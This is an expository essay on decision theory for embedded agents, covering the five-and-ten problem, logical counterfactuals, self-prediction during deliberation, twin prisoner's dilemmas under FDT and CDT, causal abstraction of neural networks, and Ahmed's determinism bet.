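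The program must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it may treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. One way to ensure this is to have it switch to another act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This is close to a chicken rule for probabilities.

But exploration shows only what happens when the program acts *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer didn't foresee it or regards it as a one-off. The program learns from such thefts that stealing is profitable, although a program that stole predictably would never get the job.

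The test from the discussion of the car at the junction also relies on the program being unsure. Under this *epistemic criterion*, a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if it is consistent with what the agent has already worked out. Someone who hasn't tried to factorise 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 3 × 3,871 = 11,613 is not prime. This doesn't lead them to a contradiction, because they know nothing that conflicts with the supposition. Once they find that 3,871 = 7 × 7 × 79, they have to drop the supposition and whatever they inferred from it alone.

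In the same way, a program that is still calculating can treat "A() = 5" and "A() = 10" as two open hypotheses about its output. This describes deliberation naturally and needs no artificial rule, but it doesn't prevent a spurious proof. The program can prove S before it concludes that it won't take the $10. At that point both acts pass the test, and S still gives taking the $10 a payoff of 0. The criterion determines which acts the program may consider, but the program needs a further rule to determine what would follow from them.

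### Leaving the code out of the model

Chris Leong's answer is to drop the information that causes the trouble. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he has the agent forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is then:

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

This is highest at p = 0, so the agent should take the $10. As with the transparent box, the agent has to forget that it maximises its payoff, because that belief would leave it only one option. Leong sees no harm in this, since an agent doesn't need to know it is a maximiser to work out which p is best. He regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets a program act as if it had forgotten.

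The method works because U's payout depends only on which bill the program takes, not on how the program chose it. Benson-Tilsen notes that in such a world the program could avoid spurious proofs even more simply, by working out what U would pay for each possible policy instead of reasoning about its own output. Researchers don't do this because they want programs that can recognise other copies of themselves and take them into account. A program that has lost the knowledge of its own code can't find out where else that code is running, so the erasure may remove something important in other problems, though it is harmless in the choice between two bills.

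Charlie Steiner suggests that the right kind of model might avoid the problem without any special effort. A naive program evaluating "What happens if I take the $10?" finds that its code outputs 5 and concludes the question is contradictory. A more sophisticated program can detect the contradiction and treat the question as one about a simplified model. In that model, a single node stands for several things that would otherwise conflict: the program takes the $10, its code outputs 10, and perhaps its programmers don't consider this a bug. Setting the node to "$10" changes all of them together, and the payoff is $10.

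Steiner thinks people do something close to this. On this view, anyone who builds a program that is good at making approximate models may solve the problem by accident, because the program will already plan with models that merge such details. This is plausible for the two bills. The program only has to leave some of what it knows about its code out of the model it uses for planning, whereas under Leong's method it has to forget the code.

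The merged node also helps in the security guard problem. If the node includes the code that the interviewer reads, then when it is set to "steals", the interviewer sees a thief's code and the program loses the job. Exploration gave the wrong answer here because it varied the theft without changing the code.

However, whether a model is good for choosing depends on what goes into the node. Suppose the programmers would have written code that takes the $5 only if they had been short of money, and that in that case they would also have put a forged $10 bill on the table. If a model merges the program's output with the programmers' finances, then whether the $10 bill is genuine depends in the model on which bill the program takes. The model is accurate about which facts go together, but it is a poor model for choosing. Requiring a good approximation doesn't rule it out, because a model that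 predicts well may include correlations that a chooser should ignore.

### Supposing that the code was different

Jessica Taylor describes two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. The first is *counterfactual non-realism*, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the acts it takes and the observations it makes. While the agent is deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use logical implication to work out what result must follow from each act. Programs that search for proofs about themselves reason this way.

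Taylor held this view for some time but later saw two problems with it. One is the spurious proof, so a non-realist probably needs something like the chicken rule. The other is that the conditionals are useful only to someone who doesn't yet know the answer. Suppose an observer with a faster computer already knows that the program takes the $5. For that observer, every sentence that begins "if the program takes the $10" is vacuously true, so such sentences can't be used to say that the program made a mistake, although it plainly lost $5.

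Her second proposal is *policy-dependent source code*. Imagine a robot that learns that its source code is A and then does X. Later it runs A and confirms that A outputs X in that situation. It wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. If we keep the code fixed, we have to suppose that A outputs both X and Y. Taylor thinks the mistake is keeping it fixed. A robot that did Y would have had a different policy and therefore different code, B, and it would have seen B when it looked.

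The code the robot reads therefore depends on its whole policy, including actions it has not yet taken. This drops the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its earlier actions. Taylor accepts this and admits that it makes problems harder to analyse.

The approach blocks the spurious proof. The program can prove that code A outputs 5, but it can't infer that taking the $10 would yield nothing, because if it took the $10 it would not be running A. It doesn't need the chicken rule, and it can still consider taking the $10 while knowing its actual code.

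A commenter objected that many programs take the $10, and nothing determines which of them B should be. Taylor agreed, and said that the choice makes no difference in most decision problems and that in others there may be a family of suitable programs. Another commenter proposed code identical to A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea that changes the code as little as possible, though she noted elsewhere that someone could design a problem in which programs with such special cases do badly.

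Demski had a deeper worry about a program that has faced the same choice many times, where going left has always paid $10 and going right has paid $5. To consider going right, the program has to suppose that its code goes right despite that experience. The most probable worlds with such code may be very unlike the actual one. For example, programmers may write such code mainly in worlds where going right usually pays well.

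Suppose, for example, that going right pays $5 in 90% of these worlds and $100 in the other 10%. The average is:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = $14.50

Because $14.50 is more than $10, the program goes right and gets $5. The $14.50 is an accurate average for the worlds where programs have such code, but the program isn't in one of those worlds.

Demski then argued that the program may never learn to stop going right. Imagine a series of slightly different programs. The Nth has an exception in its code that makes it go right if it has had at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If about one in ten of these programs is in a very rewarding world, there is likely to be one by around N = 10. Whenever the actual program has gone right on less than 10% of its turns, the program in the rewarding world would go right, so the actual program copies it until its own share is back to 10%.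 If it goes right a tenth of the time, it averages $9.50 instead of $10. Demski admitted that this was a loose sketch of how such a program might reason.

Taylor replied that the rival view has to imagine something stranger. Suppose the program thinks of itself as maximising its payoff, and considers going right on the tenth turn. There are three possible explanations:

- going right really does maximise its payoff;
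- it is maximising something else;
- it isn't a maximiser at all.

If we keep the code fixed and suppose it outputs "right", we have to accept the first explanation, which is the hardest to believe. Taylor thinks a program that plans to go right on a particular turn should expect to find that it isn't a pure maximiser. She conceded that worlds of the second and third kinds might still be strange in a way that causes trouble. Unusual choices would be evidence that an unusual process had produced the program, much as smoking is evidence of a lesion. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his example.

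Demski seems to be right about the example. Taylor's reply shows which explanation we should believe *if we learn* that the program went right, but a program choosing a direction needs to know what going right would pay here. How the rewards vary across worlds that produce different programs is irrelevant. We could fix this by changing the code and holding the rewards fixed, so that going right pays $5 and the program goes left. But this is an intervention on the code, so it needs the same kind of diagram to separate what depends on the code from what is only correlated with it. It also brings back an unexplained mismatch between the code and the programmers who wrote it, which Taylor wanted to remove by letting the past differ too.

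### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Philosophers were arguing about agents who predict their own choices long before the five-and-ten program existed. Wolfgang Spohn, in the 1970s, and later Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent should assign no probabilities to its own options. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes this strong thesis from a weaker one, that a deliberating agent never gives an option a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The chicken rule enforces something like the weak thesis, since it prevents the program from proving which bill it will leave behind.

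Spohn's argument connects probabilities with bets. If someone thinks an event is 60% likely, they should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it happens. Their probability for the event equals their betting rate, which is the price divided by the prize. Spohn argued that this connection doesn't hold for bets on one's own acts.

The two bills show why. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that it will take the $5:

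| Price | Prize if it takes the $5 | Betting rate | Net gain | Total from the $5 and the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $18 | 2/3 | $6 | $11 |
| $4 | $6 | 2/3 | $2 | $7 |

The agent should accept the first bet and take the $5, because $11 is more than $10. It should refuse the second bet and take the $10. Both bets have the same betting rate, so the agent has no fixed rate for taking the $5. Spohn concluded that it also has no probability for taking the $5.

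Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes the agent is certain to take the $5 if it accepts the first bet. Accepting a bet on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it, and an agent that doubts it will follow through might reasonably refuse to risk $12. If the agent has no doubts because it is certain of its own rationality, and can work out which act is rational, it already predicts its choice with certainty. The argument for the strong thesis would then depend on denying the weak one.

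A more cautious version of the argument is that merely offering the bet changes how likely the act is, so the bet can't measure the original probability. According to Rabinowicz, this argument would also rule out probabilities for future choices, which Levi himself allowed, because a bet on what I will do next month can also give me a reason to do it. We could measure those probabilities by asking which bets people would accept if they were going to immediately forget the bets. But the same method might work for a present choice, unless there is no time to forget.

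Levi's own argument is closer to the program's situation. Suppose the agent is offered a bet that costs $1 and pays $1 if it takes the $10. If it accepts the bet and takes the $10, it ends up with $10, the same as without the bet. Levi infers that the agent is willing to bet on taking the $10 at a rate of 1, so its probability of taking the $10 must be 1 and its probability of taking the $5 must be 0. He also holds that an act isn't a real option for someone who is certain not to do it. The $10 would then be the agent's only option, and the advice to take the better bill would rule out nothing. To avoid this result, Levi denies that the agent has probabilities for its options.

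Rabinowicz accepts that the agent is willing to take the $10 and the bet *together*, but not that it must be willing to take the bet considered by itself. He compares the agent to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. The driver is happy to change lanes and accelerate, but if he isn't sure he will change lanes, he has good reason not to accelerate. Similarly, an agent with any doubt about which bill it will take should refuse a bet where it might lose $1 and can't gain anything. Levi defended his position in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply he wrote for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday.

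In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek finds the strong thesis implausible from the start, because someone deliberating is uncertain what they will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He imagines a person choosing between jobs at two universities. If one dean raises the salary by $10,000, the person would naturally think they have become more likely to accept that dean's offer, even though they are still deciding.

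The thesis would also rule out probabilities for other events. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her being worried, because the two would have to be equal.

Hájek argues against Levi that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally before it knows which choice is rational. It deliberates to find out, and until it finishes, the worse options remain possible as far as it knows. Levi could answer that an ideal agent sees the best option immediately. Hájek replies that such an agent doesn't deliberate, so the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation. He cites Robert Stalnaker's remark that an agent who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs has no use for calculation. The five-and-ten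 program falls between these two kinds of agent, because it has to calculate, but the search that evaluates its options can also reveal its choice.

Hájek adds that someone who is certain to choose red wine is still *able* to choose white. This seems right, and it removes Levi's reason for thinking that predicting a choice with certainty leaves only one option. But it doesn't settle what the five-and-ten program would get from the other option. If the probability of taking the $5 is 0, the usual formula for the payoff conditional on taking it divides by zero. Rabinowicz suggests that conditional probabilities needn't come from that formula, so an agent might know what each act would lead to while assigning the act itself no probability, or a probability of 0. That would be enough for evidential decision theory (EDT), although the agent would have to get the conditional probabilities from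 somewhere else.

Both sides have considered a compromise in which the agent makes predictions about itself but doesn't use them to choose. Rabinowicz describes a version in which one part of the mind estimates the probabilities and another chooses without receiving them. Huw Price, who defends a form of the thesis, has suggested that a deliberating agent's probabilities for its own options are "muted" and don't guide the decision. Hájek questions whether a probability with no effect on action is a probability at all. He also considers the suggestion a retreat from the thesis, since a muted probability still exists.

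The compromise is easier to accept for the program. In one part of its memory it could keep a proof that it will take the $10, and in another part it could use a model of only the bills and their values. People do something similar. *Embedded Agency* observes that someone who knows they will take the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5, and that this odd prediction does no harm because they still see that the $5 is worth less. The program's odd prediction was about the $10, and it had no separate model in which a $10 bill was worth $10.

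## Two copies of one program: what counts as one agent

A program choosing between two bills can safely leave its own code out of its model, but doing so is riskier when the same code is also running elsewhere. Suppose a researcher runs one deterministic program on two computers and has the two runs play a prisoner's dilemma. Both receive the same input, a full description of the game, and they can't communicate. Each run's goal is to maximize its own winnings.

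| | Second run cooperates | Second run defects |
|---|---|---|
| First run cooperates | $200 each | First gets $0, second gets $300 |
| First run defects | First gets $300, second gets $0 | $100 each |

We can model the runs as two separate choosers, each with its own node for its action. If q is the probability that the other run cooperates, then for either run:

EU(cooperate) = 200q
EU(defect) = 300q + 100(1 − q) = 200q + 100

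Defecting is better by $100 whatever q is. But we can also model both runs with a single node, the output of the program on this input. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives each run $200 and setting it to "defect" gives each $100, so cooperating is better. Functional decision theory (FDT) uses the single node, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

One run can't cooperate while the other defects, because the same code gives the same output on the same input. The model with two nodes includes those outcomes anyway. A causal theorist can defend this apparent mistake by saying that interventions often create situations that the past rules out, as do(right) did for the ball machine, so we need some other reason to prefer one node to two.

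### Independence as a test

John Wentworth looks for that reason in a general account of coarse-grained models. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he starts from the fact that an agent's model of the world has to be smaller than the world, so it must leave things out. The agent still has to use the model to answer questions like "What would happen if I dropped this apple on that table?" and to recognise its own computations in the model, including any copies of itself.

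*Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020) applies this to two runs of one program. Wentworth observes that calling running code "an agent" is already a coarse description. It leaves out the loops, function calls and arithmetic, and keeps only the claim that the output maximises some objective, given the input. He asks when this description is valid, rather than what the agent should do.

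His test is that the details a model drops from one part must be independent of the details it drops from the other parts, once we know the coarse variables. Let x₁ and x₂ be the full states of two parts, and h₁ and h₂ their coarse summaries. The test is then:

P(x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂) = P(x₁ | h₁) × P(x₂ | h₂)

Astronomers can treat distant stars as points because they pass this test, at least approximately. The coarse variables are each star's mass, momentum and centre of mass. Once these are known, knowing how the plasma churns in one star doesn't help predict the plasma in another. An astronomer's prediction of flares on the sun should therefore not depend on the flares on other stars. The model fails when two stars come close enough to tear each other apart, because the way matter is arranged inside them then affects how they move.

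One commenter asked whether the model would also fail if two distant stars happened to be identical. Wentworth replied that a coincidence doesn't make the model fail, just as two independent dice sometimes show the same number. The model fails only if the details are *systematically* correlated.

Two runs of one program are correlated in this way. Suppose programmers can write a money-maximising program in two equally likely styles. The coarse description "maximises its money" fits both. If the details of the two runs were independent, both runs would have the first style with probability 1/4. But they come from the same file, so the probability is 1/2. A model that treats each run as a separate agent therefore fails the test.

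Wentworth's remedy is to draw one box around both runs and their source code. The shared details are then all inside one part of the model, so they can't be correlated with details the model has dropped from another part. To count as an agent, the contents of the box must still maximise something, so drawing a box around every run of an arbitrary script isn't enough.

This approach could settle what "optimal" means before anyone gives advice. Defecting is optimal if each run has its own set of choices, and cooperating is optimal if they share a set. Decision theorists usually argue about which set is right. Wentworth hopes to replace that argument with a question that has a definite answer, namely which model is valid. He adds that the test may explain why agents sometimes choose at random, since randomness could make the details of one run independent of the other's.

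### Two gaps in the argument

Wentworth says that his proposal has "huge glaring holes" and describes two. One is that the correlated details may not matter. Each run's earnings depend only on whether the runs cooperate or defect, not on the style of their code, so it is unclear why an agent should care that a model gets the correlation between their styles wrong. Wentworth has no answer, which he calls "kind of embarrassing".

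He does suggest a partial answer. If the agent doesn't yet know what its program will output, it can use what it knows about the code to infer how the two outputs are related. Suppose programs in one style cooperate, programs in the other defect, and the agent doesn't know which style it has. A model that treats the details of the two runs as independent gives a probability of 1/2 that one run cooperates and the other defects. The true probability is zero, and the difference affects how much money the agent should expect.

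This seems right but incomplete, because the code matters here only as *evidence* about the outputs. Evidence of that kind also links smoking to the lesion, and most theorists in this debate don't want an agent to abstain from smoking because of that link. Wentworth suspects that a better version would have the agent discard information about its own behaviour and replace it with other information. This resembles Leong's erasure method and would need a similar rule about what to discard.

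The test may also be too strict. Wentworth compares the two runs to two organisms of the same species, since the genome of one contains information about the genome of the other. By that standard, a model that treats two cats as separate agents also fails, but it would be odd to conclude that each cat chooses for all cats. The test must ignore correlations that don't matter, so Wentworth needs an answer to the problem he found embarrassing.

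The other gap concerns programs that behave alike without sharing any details. Suppose two unconnected teams write programs that compute the same function in different ways. The details are independent, so the test allows us to model the programs as two agents, and each can then defect. Under FDT, each should cooperate because both compute the same function.

Wentworth defers here to Abram Demski, who has argued that a decision theory should handle behaviour that is correlated *for a reason*, but needn't cover agents that just happen to have the same code. This is plausible when the match is pure accident. But Wentworth's example is convergent evolution, in which separate species develop similar traits because they face similar problems. Facing similar problems is a reason for similar behaviour, even when the underlying mechanisms have nothing in common.

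### Known details and unknown ones

Charlie Steiner, who proposed the merged node for the two bills, told Wentworth that he couldn't avoid *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Wentworth answered that people mostly use coarse models because they never had the details, rather than because of logical uncertainty. For example, someone who hears "there's a tree over there" doesn't know its size or type, and someone who runs a script usually has no idea what the transistors are doing.

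Steiner agreed about those cases but pointed to others in which people have the details and discard them, such as when they treat someone as a rational agent despite knowing facts that contradict this. He would call that logical uncertainty and the tree case ordinary ignorance. He added that the coarse model is the same either way and equally useful for planning.

Wentworth thought that every coarse model gives correct answers to a certain set of questions and shouldn't be used for others. He therefore didn't accept that the details contradict the model, just as leaving out potholes doesn't make a street map of New York false.

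This works well for maps and stars, since we can check the coarse answer against the detailed one. It is harder to apply to a program that in fact defects. We can't use the detailed model to check what would happen if the program cooperated until we say what to change. Another commenter made the related point that a decision problem is addressed to "you" and assumes from the start that you have options, whereas Wentworth compares two descriptions of a system from the outside. Wentworth agreed that he had largely been trying to remove the first-person view.

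### Programs as causal diagrams

We can say exactly what to change if we treat the running program as a causal system. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017) defines an intervention on a program as a modified program that sets some variables at the start and then skips any instruction that would alter them. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing it, with all the others held fixed, can change the other's final value. Drawing an arrow for each direct cause gives a causal diagram of the program.

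Icard's example is about three neighbours. Bea and Cam would each like to help Alf if he were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other already is. The program has four lines:

```
if Alf is in trouble and Cam is not helping, Bea intends to help
if Alf is in trouble and Bea is not helping, Cam intends to help
Bea helps if she intends to
Cam helps if he intends to
```

At the start, nobody is in trouble or helping. If we intervene so that Alf is in trouble, Bea and Cam both form the intention to help before either has acted, so both help. If we also hold "Bea is helping" fixed from the start, Cam never forms the intention and doesn't help, even though Bea would have helped anyway. We need to be equally careful about when we fix an agent's output, since other parts of a program may read it during the run.

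These interventions change the program, so they involve no contradiction, but the diagram can still be hard to draw. Icard proves that a search can confirm that one variable directly affects another, but that no procedure can confirm in every case that it doesn't.

Wentworth draws programs in a similar way, showing each call of a function as another copy of the same block. For example, the factorial function f multiplies the whole numbers up to n, so f(3) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The diagram for f(5) contains a block for f(4), which contains a block for f(3), and so on. If we set f(3) to 11, then f(4) becomes 44 and f(5) becomes 220 instead of 120.

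Now suppose a program calls f(3) twice and adds the results. We can change what one call returns, or change the definition of f so that every call returns something else. The prisoner's dilemma also contains two calls of one function. Here is what each change does, if the program in fact defects:

| Change | f(3) + f(3) | Money for the first run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 6 = 12 | $100 |
| The first call returns 11, or "cooperate" | 11 + 6 = 17 | $0 |
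| The definition changes, so both calls do | 11 + 11 = 22 | $200 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) compares the first two rows and recommends that the run defect, while FDT compares the first and third and recommends that it cooperate. Both changes are consistent, and anyone with access to the computers could make either.

The diagram doesn't show which change an agent should imagine. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with three gates, each of which checks whether its two inputs match. We can fix one gate's output or replace the function it computes. Neither change alters the functions of the other two gates, although all three gates compute the same one. To change all three gates at once, we have to add a node for the function they share. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides disagree about whether to add such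 a node for the program both players run.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), would answer the two questions separately, like the two-boxers who advise becoming a one-boxer before the prediction. He applies CDT to kinds of person as well as to acts. On this view, the programmer should write a file that cooperates, because the file controls both runs, but a single run should defect, because it controls only its own output.

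### When the copies are not exact

So far the two runs have come from one file. MacAskill's main objection is about cases where they don't. Applying FDT then requires determining whether two physical processes compute the same function, and he thinks no fact settles this.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land that are identical, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both places, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then negates the answer, so the two compute different functions. If people in the foreign land use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function but display the results differently. He concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that which function each computes depends on how we read the display.

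FDT's defenders accept that they need to explain this. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) base the theory on subjunctive dependence, a relation meant to hold between different implementations of one function. They note that a full version requires a theory of "logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity".

One reply to the calculator example is that FDT needs the two outputs to *depend* on the same thing, which they can do even if they differ. Anyone who learns what the ordinary calculator shows can work out what the foreign one shows, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, suppose one run of a program writes 1 for "cooperate" and its twin writes 0. The payoffs depend on what the researcher's equipment does with each signal, and the agent can work this out without deciding whether the two runs "really" compute one function.

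This answers the example but not the whole objection. MacAskill's harder case is a process unrelated to the agent. On most accounts of computation, a physical process performs a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's steps, and there are very many ways to match them. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. The agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagines a different output, and might choose on that basis.

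Requiring a correlation to exist for a reason would help here. If the match is an accident, details of the economy provide no information about details of the agent's code, so a model that treats them separately would pass Wentworth's test. But this requirement can't be enough by itself, because the lesion is also correlated with smoking for a reason.

Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, offers a more practical answer. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents get into the situation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the researcher copies a file onto two computers. Whatever program we put in the file will run on both, so we can compare programs without interpreting any symbols. This works well whenever somebody has set up the problem this way, but it is less helpful to an agent that meets a stranger and wonders how similar they are.

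MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice must jump at some arbitrary point. Imagine a series of opponents that gradually become less like the agent. At the beginning FDT recommends cooperating and at the end it recommends defecting, so somewhere a tiny physical difference has to change the advice. Suppose r is the probability that the opponent would do whatever the agent does. Then:

EU(cooperate) = 200r
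EU(defect) = 100r + 300(1 − r) = 300 − 200r

Cooperating is better if r is above 75%. The recommended act changes abruptly at that point, but both acts are worth $150 there, so an agent that chooses the wrong act near the threshold loses almost nothing. Every theory based on maximising expected utility has abrupt changes like this. However, the reply depends on r being the probability of something. If there is no fact about whether the opponent's output depends on the agent's function, it is unclear what the agent is 75% sure of.

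### Mappings that fit almost anything

The idea that computation depends on interpretation is much older than FDT. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that we can match the successive states of almost any object, even a rock, to the steps of a simple computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the usual response, that a matching must work for every input. We may be able to read one run of a device as 3 × 3 = 9, but the device multiplies only if it would also have given the right answers for other numbers.

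The response excludes rocks but leaves some ambiguity. The same paper describes a device that computes either AND or OR, depending on what uses its output. For example, a gate might give a high voltage only when both inputs are high. This gate computes AND if high means "true", but OR if high means "false", because the output is then "true" whenever at least one input is. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that even theories that tie computation to physical mechanisms rely on choices about states and boundaries that the physical facts don't settle.

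A stronger response is to require the matching to survive interventions, as causal abstraction does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this isn't enough for neural networks. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that give the same answers on a task. It says that some mapping makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, provided that:

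- the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite strings of text do;
- each layer of the network keeps all the information about the input;
- in each layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The result holds partly because, under these conditions, each layer still contains the whole input. A complicated enough mapping can therefore recover the input and compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have had. If we then change that value, the mapping can supply an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the network passes the test because the mapping carries out the algorithm.

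Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. In one experiment, a language model had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the person named second is the giver, then picks the person who isn't the giver. To test a mapping, they replaced the part of the model's internal state that supposedly records this with the corresponding part from a sentence in which the person named first is the giver. If the mapping is right, the model should now answer "Kristi".

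The models passed this test almost perfectly with a complicated non-linear mapping, even before training, when their internal connections were random and they couldn't do the task. With a linear mapping that could only rotate or reflect the internal state, the result roughly followed how well the model could do the task. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, but the theorem doesn't depend on size.

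The theorem confirms only part of MacAskill's objection, because it holds the inputs and outputs fixed, whereas the calculators differ in how people read the output. Two networks that give the same answers compute the same function in FDT's sense, whatever steps they take. The result matters more when a process is supposed to compute the agent's function as a step in something larger, as a predictor does when it works out F(x) and then fills a box. If any mapping is allowed, we can find F(x) inside every predictor that meets the theorem's conditions and fills the box in the right cases, including one that never modelled the agent's reasoning.

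Not every predictor meets the theorem's conditions. MacAskill describes one that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. That predictor has discarded nearly everything about the agent, so the theorem gives no reason to expect F(x) in its forecast. MacAskill treats such predictors as a separate objection, because FDT would recommend taking both boxes against them even though they seem to present the same problem as other predictors.

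### Which mappings to allow

In response, researchers have proposed several ways to restrict the mappings, many of which allow only linear ones. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find the circuit of three matching gates inside a network that had learned to compare pairs of objects. But linear mappings can miss information that a network stores non-linearly, as some small networks do with sequences of symbols. They also don't guarantee a unique answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits how far its linear maps can stretch the internal state, and notes that more than one mapping may connect the same pair of models.

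Others start from a grouping of the network's parts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes the groups and the abstraction as given and studies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve that abstraction. This is useful once somebody has chosen the groups, but it doesn't provide a way to choose them.

A researcher could also weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. Philosophers have suggested allowing only "natural" mappings, or requiring some independent reason to think that an internal state represents what the mapping implies. Geiger and colleagues point out that these requirements must be justified by something other than control, because a researcher can use even a contrived mapping to manipulate the network exactly as the algorithm predicts.

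They prefer to ask whether a mapping helps to predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we think she does it by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results. We should then expect her to succeed with arrows as well as faces. The contrived mappings do badly by this standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues still count a network with a contrived mapping as implementing the algorithm, but deny that this explains much.

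These restrictions handle MacAskill's examples fairly well. Two runs of one file match without any translation. The foreign calculator matches the ordinary one if we multiply its display by −1, which is about as simple as a linear mapping can be. Matching the US economy to a decision function would presumably take a very complicated mapping, which would fail as soon as the economy or the input changed. MacAskill could reply that we chose the restrictions because they give these answers. That is partly true, but scientists also have reasons unrelated to decision theory for preferring simple mappings.

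Partial copies remain difficult. Suppose the program plays against an updated version of itself, with some code rewritten and some of its training repeated. A simple mapping might match most of the two versions' internal steps, and might also predict the new version's choices in games that neither has played before. With the payoffs above, the program should cooperate only if there is more than a 75% chance that the new version would do whatever the program does. A good match between their internal steps is some evidence for this, but none of the proposed restrictions gives a way to turn the match into a probability.

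## A bet on the distant past: choice under deterministic laws

If the laws of nature are deterministic, every choice is correlated with the state of the world at any earlier time, much as two runs of the same program are correlated with each other. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed uses this correlation to argue against causal decision theory (CDT) without relying on copies or predictors.

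In his example, Billie offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand. Suzie accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raises her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2: lowers her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

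Suzie is certain that determinism is true, but she doesn't know whether P is. She knows that if she lowers her hand, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is true. If she raises it, P is false. Bet 2 is therefore certain to win $1 and Bet 1 to lose $1, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends Bet 2.

A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can affect the state of the world in 10 million BC. If p is the probability of P, then:

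EU(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
EU(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends the bet that Suzie is certain to lose.

The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many causal theorists willingly take both boxes and leave with less money. Ahmed thinks CDT's recommendation is harder to accept in his case. Everyone he tried the case on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal theorists, who insisted that CDT must recommend it too. The case also needs only an agent who believes in determinism, as many sensible people do, rather than a supernatural predictor.

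A causal theorist might want to exclude the $10 win and the $10 loss, since neither can happen. Ahmed replies that CDT can't do this, because the value of an act in CDT depends on what *would* happen if the agent did it, even when she is certain not to. Another response is that Suzie's hand does affect the past. On the "agency theory" of causation, one event causes another if the two would still be correlated when a free agent directly controlled the first. Suzie's choice then causes P to be true or false, and CDT recommends Bet 2. But this makes every act a cause of its own causes, and Ahmed doubts that such a relation should be called causation.

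Giving up determinism doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the laws involve chance, and a proposition Q about the distant past is 20% likely given that Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely given that she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. On average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents, but CDT still recommends raising. This version is less persuasive, though, because it closely resembles Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, and someone who takes both boxes there has no obvious reason to act differently here.

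### What would have been different

Suppose that Suzie lowers her hand. What else would have been different if she had raised it? Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, lists three claims that each seem true in a deterministic world:

- no law of nature would have been violated;
- the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same;
- something that is actually true would have been false.

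They conflict if we also accept that when certain things would have been true, anything they together entail would have been true too. The initial conditions and the laws together entail everything that actually happens, including that she lowers her hand.

David Lewis rejects the first claim. In his account, the nearest worlds where Suzie raises her hand match the actual world until shortly before she raises it. Then a small "miracle" violates the actual laws, such as one extra neuron firing in her brain, and everything after that follows the actual laws again. P depends only on the actual laws and the state of the world in 10 million BC. That state is the same in all these worlds, so P has the same truth value whichever bet she takes. This is the reasoning behind Bet 1.

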